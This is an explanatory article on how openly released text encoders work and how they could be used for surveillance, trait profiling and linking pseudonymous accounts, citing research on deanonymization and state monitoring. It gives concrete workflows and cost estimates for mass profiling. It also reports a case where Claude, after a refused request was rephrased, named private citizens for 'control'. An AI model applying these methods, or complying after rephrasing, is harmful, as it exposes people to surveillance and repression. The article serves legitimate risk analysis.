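# Openly released text encoders and the risk of surveillance, doxxing and harassment

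## Text encoders, embeddings and open release

A text encoder is a machine-learning model that turns text, from a single word to a long document, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Similar texts get embeddings that are close together, so software can use embeddings to compare and search texts, even when they have no words in common. Search engines and chatbots rely on encoders, and Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Alibaba and others put some of theirs online for anyone to download. Encoders work equally well on private people's forum posts, reviews and chat messages, so freely downloadable ones raise questions about surveillance, harassment and doxxing (publishing a person's identity or private details without consent).

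### How an encoder works

A chatbot and a text encoder usually run on the same kind of neural network, the transformer. A chatbot generates a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, while an encoder turns text into a list of numbers. In *Qwen3 Embedding*, a blog post about a family of encoders from Alibaba, Willison ran the smallest of them on the word "hi" and got 1,024 numbers. A full page of prose would also have produced 1,024 numbers.

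*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's current open encoder works. The model splits the text into tokens and looks up a starting list of 512 numbers for each. Twenty-four layers then adjust every token's numbers based on all the other tokens, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". The model averages the tokens' lists into one, converts the average to 768 numbers, and scales the result to a standard length.

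Many encoders began as text generators. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) divides multilingual encoders into those built on networks designed for encoding and those adapted from the large language models behind chatbots. Google adapted EmbeddingGemma 2 from a Gemma 4 model, removing the rule that each token may draw only on the tokens before it. A generator needs that rule because the later words do not exist yet, but an encoder receives the whole text at once.

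### Contrastive training

What places similar texts close together is contrastive training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, a survey of the field, describe it as the standard method for nearly all current encoders. Developers gather pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or a post and a comment on it. Each training step takes one text (the anchor), its partner (the positive) and some texts that have nothing to do with it (the negatives), and changes the model slightly so that the anchor moves towards the positive and away from the negatives. With invented similarity scores:

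```
anchor:  "The boiler broke and my landlord won't answer"

  pull   "Tenants' rights when the heating fails"    0.40 -> 0.80
  push   "Trail shoes for muddy ground"              0.40 -> 0.10
```

The quantity that training drives down is a loss:

loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / ( e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the anchor and the positive, each s⁻ is the similarity between the anchor and one negative, and τ, the temperature, is a small constant that magnifies differences. With τ at 0.1, the example's loss starts at 0.69, because the model scores the tenants' guide and the shoes as equally similar to the anchor, and ends at about 0.001.

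Negatives take almost no extra work to obtain, because developers process many pairs together and can use the texts from the other pairs in the batch as negatives for each anchor. This favours very large batches. Zhang and colleagues give a batch size of 32,768 for E5, an earlier Microsoft family. Developers also add "hard" negatives, which are texts that only appear to match the anchor, such as a guide to tenants' deposits, so that the model learns finer distinctions.

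Text encoders are trained on large amounts of text, some of it informal writing by ordinary people on forums and social media. Microsoft (2026) trained its Harrier encoders on more than 2 billion loosely matched examples, followed by over 10 million of higher quality. Zhang and colleagues include social media posts and comments among the usual sources of training data, and NVIDIA (2026) lists a set of Reddit titles and posts in the model card (the documentation that accompanies a model) for Nemotron-3-Embed-8B.

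### Measuring closeness

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings x and y:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

To get x · y, multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products. ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Three sentences with invented embeddings of three numbers each show the working:

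| | Sentence | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The landlord raised my rent. | (2, 2, 1) |
| B | This flat costs more from May. | (1, 2, 2) |
| C | Our goalkeeper saved a penalty. | (1, −2, 2) |

The squares of the numbers in each embedding add up to 9, so each embedding has length 3. For A and B, the products are 2, 4 and 2, which add up to 8, so the similarity is 8 divided by 3 × 3, or 0.89. For A and C, the products are 2, −4 and 2, so the similarity is 0. The similarity of B and C is 1/9, or 0.11. A and B, the two housing complaints, are close together even though they share no words.

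Real scores look much the same. NVIDIA's model card lists scores for four questions and four passages. Each question scores between 0.66 and 0.80 against the passage that answers it. Nearly all the mismatched pairs score within about 0.06 of zero. The exceptions, at 0.11, are a question about eczema with a passage about pollen, and the reverse. One of the best matches, at 0.79, is between a request in plain English and a few lines of computer code.

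Such a score is not a probability, and the same figure can mean different things in different models. Vera and colleagues added a penalty during training to make EmbeddingGemma 2's scores more dependable for tasks that need a fixed cut-off.

### What closeness stands for

The choice of training pairs determines what an embedding's 768 numbers mean, which nobody can tell by looking at them. Zhang and colleagues note that developers can turn a classification dataset into training pairs by treating any two texts with the same label as a positive pair, and the label can be almost anything. Topic labels produce an encoder that groups texts by subject. Their survey also lists datasets labelled for emotion and toxic language, and training on those groups texts by mood or hostility. If the texts in each pair take the same side in a dispute, texts that share an opinion will tend to end up close together.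 Pairing texts by the same writer on different subjects produces an authorship encoder, which places one person's texts together whatever they are about. A personal trait such as age or occupation could also serve as the label, to the extent that it shows in how or what people write.

The general-purpose encoders at the top of the leaderboards mostly capture meaning, which can include information about the writer. Someone who posts about night shifts on a children's ward and about renewing a visa has disclosed something about their job and nationality, and an encoder will place those posts near similar ones even if its developers never considered either trait. Many recent encoders also accept a short description of the task along with the text, so a single model can produce one embedding for search and another for grouping.

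### Nearest-neighbour search, precision and recall

Nearest-neighbour search finds the stored embeddings most similar to a query's embedding. The operator runs every text in a collection through the encoder once and saves the resulting embeddings. The encoder then embeds each query, and the software returns the texts whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. For very large collections, approximate methods skip most of the comparisons, so they sometimes miss a neighbour.

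Embeddings of a million posts, at 768 numbers each and four bytes per number, take up only about 3 gigabytes. According to Google's *EmbeddingGemma* page, users can cut the model's embeddings to 128 numbers with little loss of quality, which would reduce the total to about half a gigabyte.

Precision and recall measure how well a search performs. Precision is the share of the search's matches that are correct, and recall is the share of all true matches that the search finds. If an archive has 200 posts about a strike, and a search for them returns 100 posts, 80 of which are about the strike, precision is 80% and recall is 40%. A stricter cut-off for what counts as a match usually raises precision and lowers recall.

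Precision also depends heavily on how rare the target is. A method that searches 100,000 accounts for one person and wrongly flags only one account in a thousand will still flag about 100 strangers. Even if it also finds the right account, its precision is about 1%.

### What people use encoders for

The most obvious use of text encoders is search, where a query finds documents that answer it even if their wording differs from the query's. Encoders are also used in retrieval-augmented generation, where software fetches relevant passages and gives them to a chatbot to draw on. Microsoft presents Harrier chiefly as a component for AI agents, which need to search many sources and keep a memory over long tasks.

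Zhang and colleagues describe several uses of embeddings that don't involve a search query. Comparing texts with each other finds duplicates, which helps in cleaning up a large archive. Clustering groups documents by theme. Embeddings can also be the input to a classifier. In content moderation, for example, a classifier trained on abusive messages can flag new ones with different wording. Small encoders also help privacy, because people can search their own files on a phone or laptop without sending them to a company.

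### Open release and the leading models

Open release means publishing a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Other developers keep the weights private and sell access through an online interface. *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) distinguishes developers who publish only weights, such as Alibaba, Tencent and NVIDIA, from projects like OpenEmbed that also publish their training data and code. Google provides both kinds of access, offering Gemini Embedding 2 through an interface and EmbeddingGemma 2 as a download. Vera and colleagues trained EmbeddingGemma 2 partly by having it imitate Gemini Embedding 2's embeddings.

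The best open encoder depends on the test. Harrier ranked first on the multilingual edition of MTEB, the field's main benchmark, in April 2026. According to Oldridge's *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (2026), NVIDIA's encoder family led RTEB, a retrieval benchmark, on 30 November. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* cautions that such rankings depend critically on how the benchmark combines its scores. Rankings also change quickly. In February, Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) page placed that model ahead of all multilingual encoders under a billion parameters, with 67.7 on multilingual MTEB. By April, a smaller Harrier model had scored 69.0.

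A text encoder's size, measured in parameters (individual weights), does not reliably predict its quality. *Bekko Embedding* (2026) describes two classes of model, one with roughly 100 to 600 million parameters and a newer one with several billion, and recommends the larger models to anyone whose hardware can run them fast enough. However, *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026) reports that IBM's 311-million-parameter text encoder beat the full EmbeddingGemma 2, which is more than twice as large, on both English and multilingual retrieval.

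| Encoder | Developer | Parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 Embed | NVIDIA | 1 billion; 8 billion | Oldridge |
| Harrier | Microsoft | 270 million; 0.6 billion; 27 billion | Microsoft |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | Google | 271 million for text alone; 744 million with images and audio | Vera and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Embedding | Alibaba | 0.6 billion; 4 billion; 8 billion | Willison |
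| Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 | IBM | 311 million | *Granite Embedding Vision R2* |
| jina-embeddings-v5-text | Jina AI | 239 million; 677 million | Jina AI |
| OpenEmbed (text and images) | Xie and collaborators | 0.8 to 9 billion | Xie |

Almost anyone can run the small models. The smallest Qwen3 file that Willison found was 639 megabytes. Google releases EmbeddingGemma 2 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and says it can run offline on consumer hardware. Free models can also perform about as well as paid services. In Microsoft's own comparison on multilingual MTEB, the 270-million-parameter Harrier scored 66.5 and the largest Harrier scored 74.3, compared with 58.9 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 69.9 for Gemini Embedding 2.

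### Dual use and doxxing

None of these developers built an encoder to spy on anyone, so misuse is a question of dual use. European Union law applies that term to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications, a definition that fits weapons better than search tools. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora et al., 2023) proposes a definition for language technology as the malicious reuse of technical and research products that were made without harmful intent. This excludes unintended side effects, such as gender bias in a translation system, and tools whose main purpose is already harmful.

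Kaffee and colleagues define harm mainly in terms of violence, which they separate from sanction, meaning violence that those in power regard as justified. On a strict reading, a security service's search of dissidents' posts might not count as harm if it followed that country's own law. But when the researchers they surveyed were asked about harmful uses of their own work, they named surveillance by governments as well as by companies.

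Surveillance was the only harm listed for retrieval and text mining, the research area closest to text encoders. Respondents nonetheless rated that area the least vulnerable to misuse of the eleven, at 2.7 out of 5. The score is weak evidence, because only 48 people completed the survey, in the spring of 2022, and an area needed just three answers to get a score.

Doxxing often invites others to harass the person exposed. It differs from deanonymization, which means linking a pseudonymous account or text to a real identity or to another account of the same person. A stalker or a police force can deanonymize someone without publishing anything.

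A text encoder can contribute to surveillance, doxxing and harassment in two ways. Someone can use it to search a body of writing for a subject, opinion or experience and find the people who wrote about it. They can also use it to compare accounts and infer that the same person is behind two of them, one of which may carry a real name.

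## Searching and sorting people's posts by meaning

To search other people's posts by meaning, an operator first collects them by scraping public pages, buying data or exporting group chats, and keeps each post's author, date and link. The operator then embeds and indexes the posts and runs a nearest-neighbour search. The query can be a sentence describing what the operator is looking for, or a few example posts whose embeddings the software averages. Someone then reads the results, starting with the closest matches.

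The same set-up can monitor people continuously. If the operator saves a query, the software can compare every new post with it and raise an alert when the similarity passes a cut-off.

### What keyword search misses

Suppose a bus company wants to know which of its drivers are planning to strike, and searches a local forum for "bus drivers planning to strike". The similarity scores here are invented:

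| Post | Contains "strike" | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None of us are clocking on Monday. Let the managers drive. | No | 0.68 |
| El lunes no sale ni un autobús. (Not one bus is going out on Monday.) | No | 0.63 |
| I'm not joining the strike, I can't afford to. | Yes | 0.74 |
| Lightning strike at the depot, no power since six. | Yes | 0.29 |

A search for the word "strike" returns the last two posts, neither from a driver who plans to stop work. The encoder finds the paraphrase. It also finds the Spanish post, because multilingual encoders learn to place translations close together. But its top result is from the driver who is refusing to strike, because encoders tend to capture the subject of a text better than the writer's position on it.

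An encoder handles a slang term well if the term was common in its training text, and poorly if people coined it recently to avoid attention. Searching with example posts helps, because the encoder can use the rest of each post even when the slang term wasn't in its training text. Keyword search works better for names, phone numbers and other exact strings, and many search systems combine it with encoder-based search.

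Researchers have tested this kind of search on signs of depression. *DS@GT at eRisk 2025* (2025) describes earlier entries to eRisk, a research competition on detecting mental health risks in online writing. In 2023 and 2024, teams had to rank sentences from people's posts by their relevance to each of the 21 symptoms in the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire. Some teams embedded the symptom descriptions and the sentences, then ranked the sentences by cosine similarity. One team used a large language model to refine its embedding-based list. In the 2025 edition, teams could submit up to 1,000 sentences per symptom, according to entrants Nunes and Ribeiro (2025).

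Keyword search does badly at this task because people rarely describe symptoms in a questionnaire's terms. Someone who has lost interest in things may write that their guitar has been in its case since March. Encoders also make mistakes, since a sentence about a brother's depression can match a symptom as closely as one about the writer's own.

A similarity ranking also has no built-in cutoff for relevance, so a search for the 1,000 nearest posts will return 1,000 posts even if nobody in the collection has written about the subject. Similarly, in the tests described in *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* (2026), encoders return a fixed number of items, out of 21, for every sentence, while a method called MSR returns only the items it extracts from the sentence.

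### Storage and computing costs

Small encoders commonly produce embeddings of 384 numbers. At 4 bytes per number, the embeddings of 100 million posts take up about 154 gigabytes. That fits on an inexpensive drive but not in the memory of an ordinary computer, where searches run fastest.

Product quantization, a standard compression method, makes the embeddings small enough to fit in a laptop's memory. The software cuts each embedding into 64 pieces of six numbers and learns 256 typical patterns for each piece. It then replaces the six numbers with a one-byte code for the closest pattern. Each post now takes 64 bytes instead of 1,536, and the whole collection takes 6.4 gigabytes. The compressed embeddings are approximate, so the ranking gets somewhat worse, but an operator can recover much of the loss by fetching extra candidates and rescoring them with the full embeddings.

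Each post has to be encoded only once, and by a rough estimate one person could afford to encode 100 million of them. A transformer performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. An encoder with 300 million parameters, about the size of IBM's Granite model, would therefore need 3 × 10¹⁰ operations for a 50-token post, or 3 × 10¹⁸ for 100 million such posts. A graphics processor (GPU) that sustains 50 trillion operations a second would finish in 60,000 seconds, or about 17 hours, which would cost about $33 if the GPU rents for $2 an hour. An 8-billion-parameter encoder would take about 18 days on the same GPU and cost nearly $900. These figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because actual speeds depend on the hardware, the length of the posts and how efficiently the software uses the GPU.

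Published experiments also need only modest equipment. In *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025) ran several language models over nearly 12,000 essays and fitted predictors to the results. The whole set of experiments took about five hours on a single A6000, a workstation GPU, so encoding the essays with just one model would take less time.

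Keeping a collection up to date takes even less computing. On the same assumptions, the small encoder would need about ten minutes to process a million new posts. Collecting the posts is probably harder than processing them, since platforms restrict scraping and many conversations take place in closed groups.

### Sorting authors by politics, health and other traits

To sort people as well as posts, an operator can train a small classifier that takes embeddings as its input. One of the simplest is logistic regression:

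p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Here x is the embedding, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the author has the trait. When w · x + b is 0, p is 0.5, and when it is 2, p is 0.88. The operator fits w and b to examples whose labels they already know. For a 384-number embedding, this means learning 385 numbers, which takes seconds on a laptop. The encoder doesn't change, so the operator can reuse the stored embeddings for every trait they have labels for.

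Operators commonly classify a person either by averaging the embeddings of that person's posts and classifying the average, or by classifying each post and combining the results.

Traits that people state outright are the easiest to recover, and may require no training. Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models*, embedded a text and a list of possible answers, such as nationalities, and picked the answer with the highest cosine similarity to the text. With BGE-Large, an open encoder, this gave the right nationality for 95% of short Wikipedia biographies and the right occupation for 95%. Accuracy was 74% for birth dates, 72% for the charge in US criminal cases, and 54% for what happened to emergency patients after triage.

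The two highest scores are weak evidence that the method can guess hidden traits, because the biographies came from the openings of Wikipedia articles, which usually state a person's nationality and occupation. Forum posts are messier than these biographies, which averaged 22 words, and few people state their nationality in them. But the method would work on those who do, and an operator would need only a list of labels to run it across a whole archive.

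Moods and dispositions are harder to predict. Soni and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each person's essays, fitted a linear model to predict that person's questionnaire scores, and tested it on people left out of the fitting. One dataset came from 120 US service workers who wrote about how they were feeling, and the other from 180 crowd workers who responded to news articles. With averaged embeddings from RoBERTa, an older open model, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.75 for how positive people felt, 0.59 for empathy and 0.53 for distress, but only 0.16 for how energetic they felt. The 0.75 probably overstates the method's accuracy, since those essays were about the writers' feelings.

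Politics is the trait with the most useful comparison. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, studied 3,511 users of Debate.org who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats. They also studied 1,992 Reddit users, whom they labelled according to whether their comments were popular in a conservative or a Democratic community. They trained classifiers on word counts and on embeddings from Sentence-BERT, an older family of open encoders. They then compared these with two chatbot-type models that received no training for the task. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, and guessing would score about 0.5:

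| Method (best version) | Debate.org users | Reddit users |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts and a classifier | 0.574 | 0.587 |
| Sentence-BERT embeddings and a classifier | 0.545 | 0.631 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.655 | 0.664 |
| GPT-4o | 0.692 | 0.735 |

The embeddings did only a little better than guessing on Debate.org, where plain word counts beat them. The comparison with the chatbot models is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, though, because Lee and colleagues gave extra weight to texts on which the chatbots reported high confidence but combined the classifiers' results by simple majority. Several of the classifiers can produce probabilities that would serve the same purpose. With a simple majority for every method, GPT-4o still leads on Reddit with 0.676, but Llama's score falls to 0.548, below the embeddings' 0.631.

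The same embeddings were much better at recognising subjects. When Lee and colleagues used them to separate political texts from all others on Debate.org, the best classifier scored 0.800. This fits the bus drivers example, where the encoder found posts about the strike but could not separate supporters from opponents. Newer encoders may be better at distinguishing political sides, and a developer could train one to do so, but Lee and colleagues tested neither.

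Classifiers trained specifically for politics are more accurate, at least on political posts. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) used one based on DeBERTaV3, an encoder, with an average accuracy of 87% across ten test datasets. The researchers ran it on 382,023 political posts from 4,439 accounts, scored each post −1 for left, 0 for centre or 1 for right, and averaged the scores for each account. They classed 1,180 accounts as left-leaning, 2,980 as right-leaning and 279 as centrist. Averaging many posts cancels out random errors, but the cut-off was zero, so an account with 51 right-wing posts and 49 left-wing ones would count as right-leaning. This method may be fine for measuring a population, but it's a poor basis for judging one person.

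Someone may be able to infer people's politics without reading their posts. *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025) estimated Twitter users' politics from the politicians they followed, assuming that people tend to follow politicians they agree with. Where follower lists are public, posts add the most information about people who follow no politicians and about traits that don't show up in whom someone follows.

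Health is one such trait, but there is little evidence about whole people rather than single sentences. According to *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans*, the eRisk collections that pair users' posting histories with their answers to the depression questionnaire cover 20, 70 and 80 people. People often reveal their location through local details such as a bus route or a school closure. An encoder can find posts that mention these details, although a keyword search can also find place names easily.

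### When the target is rare

A rare target lowers precision in a search for posts just as it does in a search for one account. Take 10 million posts, of which 1,000 are relevant, and a search that finds 90% of the relevant ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It makes 900 correct flags. One per cent of the other 9,999,000 posts is 99,990, so there are also about 100,000 wrong flags:

precision = 900 / (900 + 99,990) = 0.9%

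Fewer than one flagged post in a hundred is relevant, even though the search is right about 99% of all posts. The false-positive rate, the share of irrelevant posts that the search wrongly flags, has to fall a long way before the results are usable. The last column assumes that a reviewer spends ten seconds on each flagged post:

| False-positive rate | Wrong flags | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
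| 1% | 99,990 | 0.9% | 280 hours |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 8% | 30 hours |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 47% | 5 hours |

The simplest way around this is to read only the top of the ranking. The first 200 results may be mostly correct. A stalker or an employer who needs only a few names can stop there, and may not mind missing matches ranked lower.

An operator who wants every relevant post can use a chatbot-type model as a second filter, much as the eRisk team refined its first ranking. If that model keeps 90% of the correct flags and rejects 99% of the wrong ones, it leaves 810 correct and about 1,000 wrong. At 25 posts per request, checking the flagged posts takes about 4,000 requests, instead of 400,000 for all 10 million. The second filter would probably do worse in practice, because the posts the encoder wrongly flagged are the ones that most resemble the target.

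Errors also add up over a person's posting history. If each irrelevant post has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, someone with 100 such posts has a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag. Requiring three flagged posts before listing anyone reduces the chance of being wrongly listed to about 8%. These figures assume that errors are independent, but they aren't, because wrong flags would tend to fall on people who write about related subjects. A search for strike organisers, for example, would repeatedly pick out labour historians and employment lawyers.

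Such a system can still do harm if its precision is poor. False matches waste the operator's time if someone checks each result, but otherwise they harm the people wrongly listed.

### Monitoring by states and contractors

The most detailed public evidence of AI in social media monitoring comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations that misused the company's Claude models. Its surveillance cases involve groups linked to China, Iran and Mali, and a commercial vendor. Its chapter on influence operations describes a network that also profiled people and was linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group.

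Anthropic does not mention text encoders anywhere in these cases. For every one of them, the use of an encoder is therefore unknown:

| Operator | What the system or operator did | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| S2T, a surveillance vendor | Labelled posts by the writer's location, social group and politics | Unknown; the operator also had a classifier of unstated type |
| Two units associated with Iranian security agencies | Analysed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts | Unknown; network analysis can work without one |
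| A Chinese municipal cyber police unit | Ran a daily monitoring pipeline and queried a government surveillance database | Unknown; how the database searches is not public |
| A suspected Chinese government contractor | Scored 15 to 30 or more news articles a day for political sensitivity | Unknown; the volume is too small to require one |
| A Chinese religious affairs desk | Compiled dossiers on religious leaders and private citizens | Unknown |
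| A consultant for Mali's state intelligence service | Built a platform to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | Unknown; the platform runs its models locally |
| The MEK-linked network | Scraped over 500 channels and grouped people by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history | Unknown |

The S2T case is the closest match to trait sorting with embeddings. The operator gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each writer's location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, rural, clerical, military, youth or diaspora), with a confidence rating for each. The system also marked members of the diaspora as supporters or opponents of the government and produced briefings in formal Arabic. Anthropic caught the operation at the pilot stage and found no evidence that the later stages of S2T's surveillance had reached real targets.

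S2T's operator had Claude do work that an encoder and a classifier could do more cheaply, though probably less accurately. In its captions, Anthropic also mentions a "classifier" that tracked hashtags and a "synthetic training corpus", which suggests that the operator was training its own model. That model might have been built on a text encoder, but simpler methods can also classify hashtags.

In the Iranian case, one unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a single year. Its analysis narrowed a large collection of tweets to a list of 39 named accounts. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 39 the unit had identified correctly by its own standards. None of the cases has a measured precision or recall.

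Some of the Chinese cases went beyond watching people. In one, Claude refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest. After the user rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", in categories that included coercive questioning and close monitoring of their movements. In another, a China-based group used separate tools to extract messages from more than 100 closed WhatsApp groups, and used Claude to profile people who might be vulnerable to recruitment because of money trouble or separation from their families.

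Several of these operations targeted people living abroad. ECNL (2026), a European organisation that works on civil society law, describes digital transnational repression as states or their proxies using digital technology to monitor, intimidate or silence people across borders. Three researchers at Citizen Lab, which studies digital threats to civil society, examine Anthropic's cases as transnational repression in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026).

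*Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a summary from the anoni.net community, describes four changes identified by three researchers. AI replaces some of the linguists, analysts and engineers that repression used to require. It can compile scattered public information into reports on people's networks, politics and whereabouts. It lets a few staff oversee repeated, partly automated reporting, and the results can support physical surveillance and coercion.

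Only part of this argument carries over to encoders. An encoder can narrow down a large collection and group people by what they write, which bears on the second and third changes. It can't translate a message, write a dossier or build a browser extension, and those tasks were much of what the operators had Claude do. Encoders would matter most for large collections, because someone with 100 million posts needs to filter them before reading, while a contractor who reads 30 articles a day does not.

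Pundyk and colleagues also point out how limited the evidence is. Anthropic could see only its own service, over a short period, and was unsure who was behind some of the operations. Its report does not show that any of the monitoring led to a physical attack. The sample is also skewed towards operators who relied on a hosted chatbot, because those are the ones its provider can catch. Someone who ran an open encoder on their own computer would not appear in such a report, so the lack of any mention of encoders is weak evidence either way.

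The Mali case is an example of this blind spot. The consultant used Claude to write the software for a platform that can generate a dossier on any phone number. The finished platform runs on models installed on the intelligence service's premises, so it was unaffected when Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

OpenAI's reporting on a Chinese campaign against critics abroad has a similar gap, because it is unknown whether the campaign used an encoder. The Online Citizen's *OpenAI reveals Chinese influence operation targeting dissidents through ChatGPT data* (2026) describes how a Chinese law enforcement official revealed the campaign by using ChatGPT as a kind of diary. The campaign's members impersonated US immigration officials and forged court documents. OpenAI's investigators matched some of the diary entries to real events, including a fake obituary. The published details are more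 about intimidation than about how the campaign found its targets.

The public record on government contracts is thinner. An article listed on Just Security's *Digital Surveillance* page argues that Pentagon deals to run commercial language models on classified networks create a surveillance capability that the department could turn on Americans. The argument doesn't establish that the Pentagon has used the models this way. It is also unknown whether the deals include text encoders. It wouldn't be surprising if they did, since developers often pair chatbots with a search system, but a system for searching internal documents is very different from one that monitors the public.

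## Linking pseudonymous accounts by what people write about

The operator can use the same nearest-neighbour search to find a person instead of a subject. They write a short description of someone, embed it, and compare it with descriptions of pseudonymous accounts. Many people are dental nurses, live in Cardiff or restore old radios, but very few fit all three descriptions. Anyone who mentions all three both under a pseudonym and under their real name has made the two accounts linkable, even if the wording is completely different.

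### The Netflix Prize attack

This kind of matching is older than modern text encoders. In October 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings from 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. The company removed names and other identifying details but left the ratings and their dates. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, worked out how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record and learn their other ratings.

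Their method takes the few ratings that the attacker knows and scores every record against them. A record earns points for each of those films it contains, and more points the closer its rating and date are to the attacker's information. The method multiplies each film's points by a weight:

weight = 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated the film)

A film with 100 ratings counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000, because sharing an obscure film is better evidence of a match than sharing a blockbuster. If the gap between the two highest-scoring records is no more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores, the method reports no match. This option is necessary because Netflix had published the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers, so the person might not be in the dataset.

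Narayanan and Shmatikov found that eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of Netflix records, even with two ratings wrong and the dates off by up to 14 days. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. The researchers drew these ratings from the Netflix records themselves, but they also ran a small test using the public ratings of a few dozen people on the film website IMDb. Two of those people matched a Netflix record. The best match scored 28 standard deviations above the runner-up for one person and 15 for the other. Nobody could confirm either match, but gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance. One of the records suggested its owner's political and religious views, which the person's IMDb ratings had not revealed.

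The attack needed structured data. Netflix and IMDb both store a film, a rating and a date, so a program can compare two accounts numerically. A forum post like "third winter on nights and the ward's heating has gone again" has no such fields, so someone has to work out that the writer has worked at a hospital for a few years. A skilled investigator could do that for one valuable target, but not for every account on a website.

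### From ratings to ordinary writing

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, adapted the Netflix attack to ordinary writing by using language models (LLMs) to do the investigator's reading. Their method has four stages:

1. Extract: a language model reads each account's posts and summarises what they reveal about the author, such as a job, a town, hobbies and opinions.
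2. Search: an encoder embeds the summaries, and a nearest-neighbour search returns the candidates closest to the query.
3. Reason: a language model reads the shortlisted summaries and picks the likeliest match. In some of the tests it can also decline to pick anyone, and a stronger model checks its choice.
4. Calibrate: the attacker gives each proposed match a confidence score and discards those below a cut-off.

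The encoder handles only the second stage, working on summaries after a language model has removed the small talk. Unlike stylistic matching, the method relies mainly on what people say. The encoders in the study came from Google and OpenAI, which offer them only as online services.

### Finding Hacker News accounts from LinkedIn profiles

In the study's main test, Lermen and colleagues started with known people and looked for their pseudonymous accounts. They collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They used a language model to strip names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, then searched for those accounts among about 89,000 active users.

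For comparison, they adapted the Netflix attack to professional life. This classical baseline describes each person by 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as programming languages, employers and cities, and gives rare attributes more weight. The table shows recall at three levels of precision:

| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical baseline | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
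| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning (low effort) | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Search and reasoning (high effort) | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the encoder alone found about 43 of the 987 people, while search and high-effort reasoning found about 445 (45.1%). The paper's analysis of pool sizes gives 33.0% for the same pool and precision, so the higher figure is less certain than it looks. By either figure, adding reasoning increased recall several times over.

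An attacker who can tolerate more mistakes can find many more people with the encoder alone. At 90% precision, the encoder correctly matched about 260 people and wrongly matched about 29. That would be good enough for someone who planned to check each match by hand.

Comparison with the baseline's 0.1% overstates the encoder's contribution, because the baseline used a fixed list of attributes while the encoder used a full biographical summary written by a language model. A keyword search over the same summaries would have helped separate the encoder's effect from that of the richer input, but the study doesn't report one.

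The encoder helps most clearly by reducing the number of comparisons. Checking every LinkedIn profile against every Hacker News account would take about 88 million. The encoder cut each person's candidates from 89,000 to 100, which left a language model with 98,700 candidate summaries to consider, about a thousandth as many.

### Why the closest candidate may be the wrong person

A made-up search shows why the reasoning stage helps so much. The query summarises a real-name profile: "Bridge engineer in Leeds since 2009. Used to live in Oslo. Keeps bees. Sings in a choir." The search returns these pseudonymous accounts:

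| Rank | Summary of the account | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bridge engineer in Leeds, keeps bees, finished university last year | 0.88 |
| 2 | Civil engineer in Leeds, sings in a choir, has never lived abroad | 0.86 |
| 3 | Beekeeper near Leeds, sings in a choir, retired from the railway in 2005 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Inspects viaducts, misses Norwegian winters, lost two hives to wasps, has choir practice on Tuesdays | 0.83 |
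| 5 | Structural engineer in Oslo, keeps bees, has never lived in Britain | 0.82 |

The fourth account is the right one. The three above it resemble the query more closely overall, but each contains a detail that rules it out. Someone who finished university last year, for example, has probably not been a bridge engineer since 2009. An encoder compresses the whole summary into one embedding, where a single contradiction may make little difference. A language model given the five summaries can detect the contradictions, but it can select the fourth account only if the encoder has put it on the shortlist.

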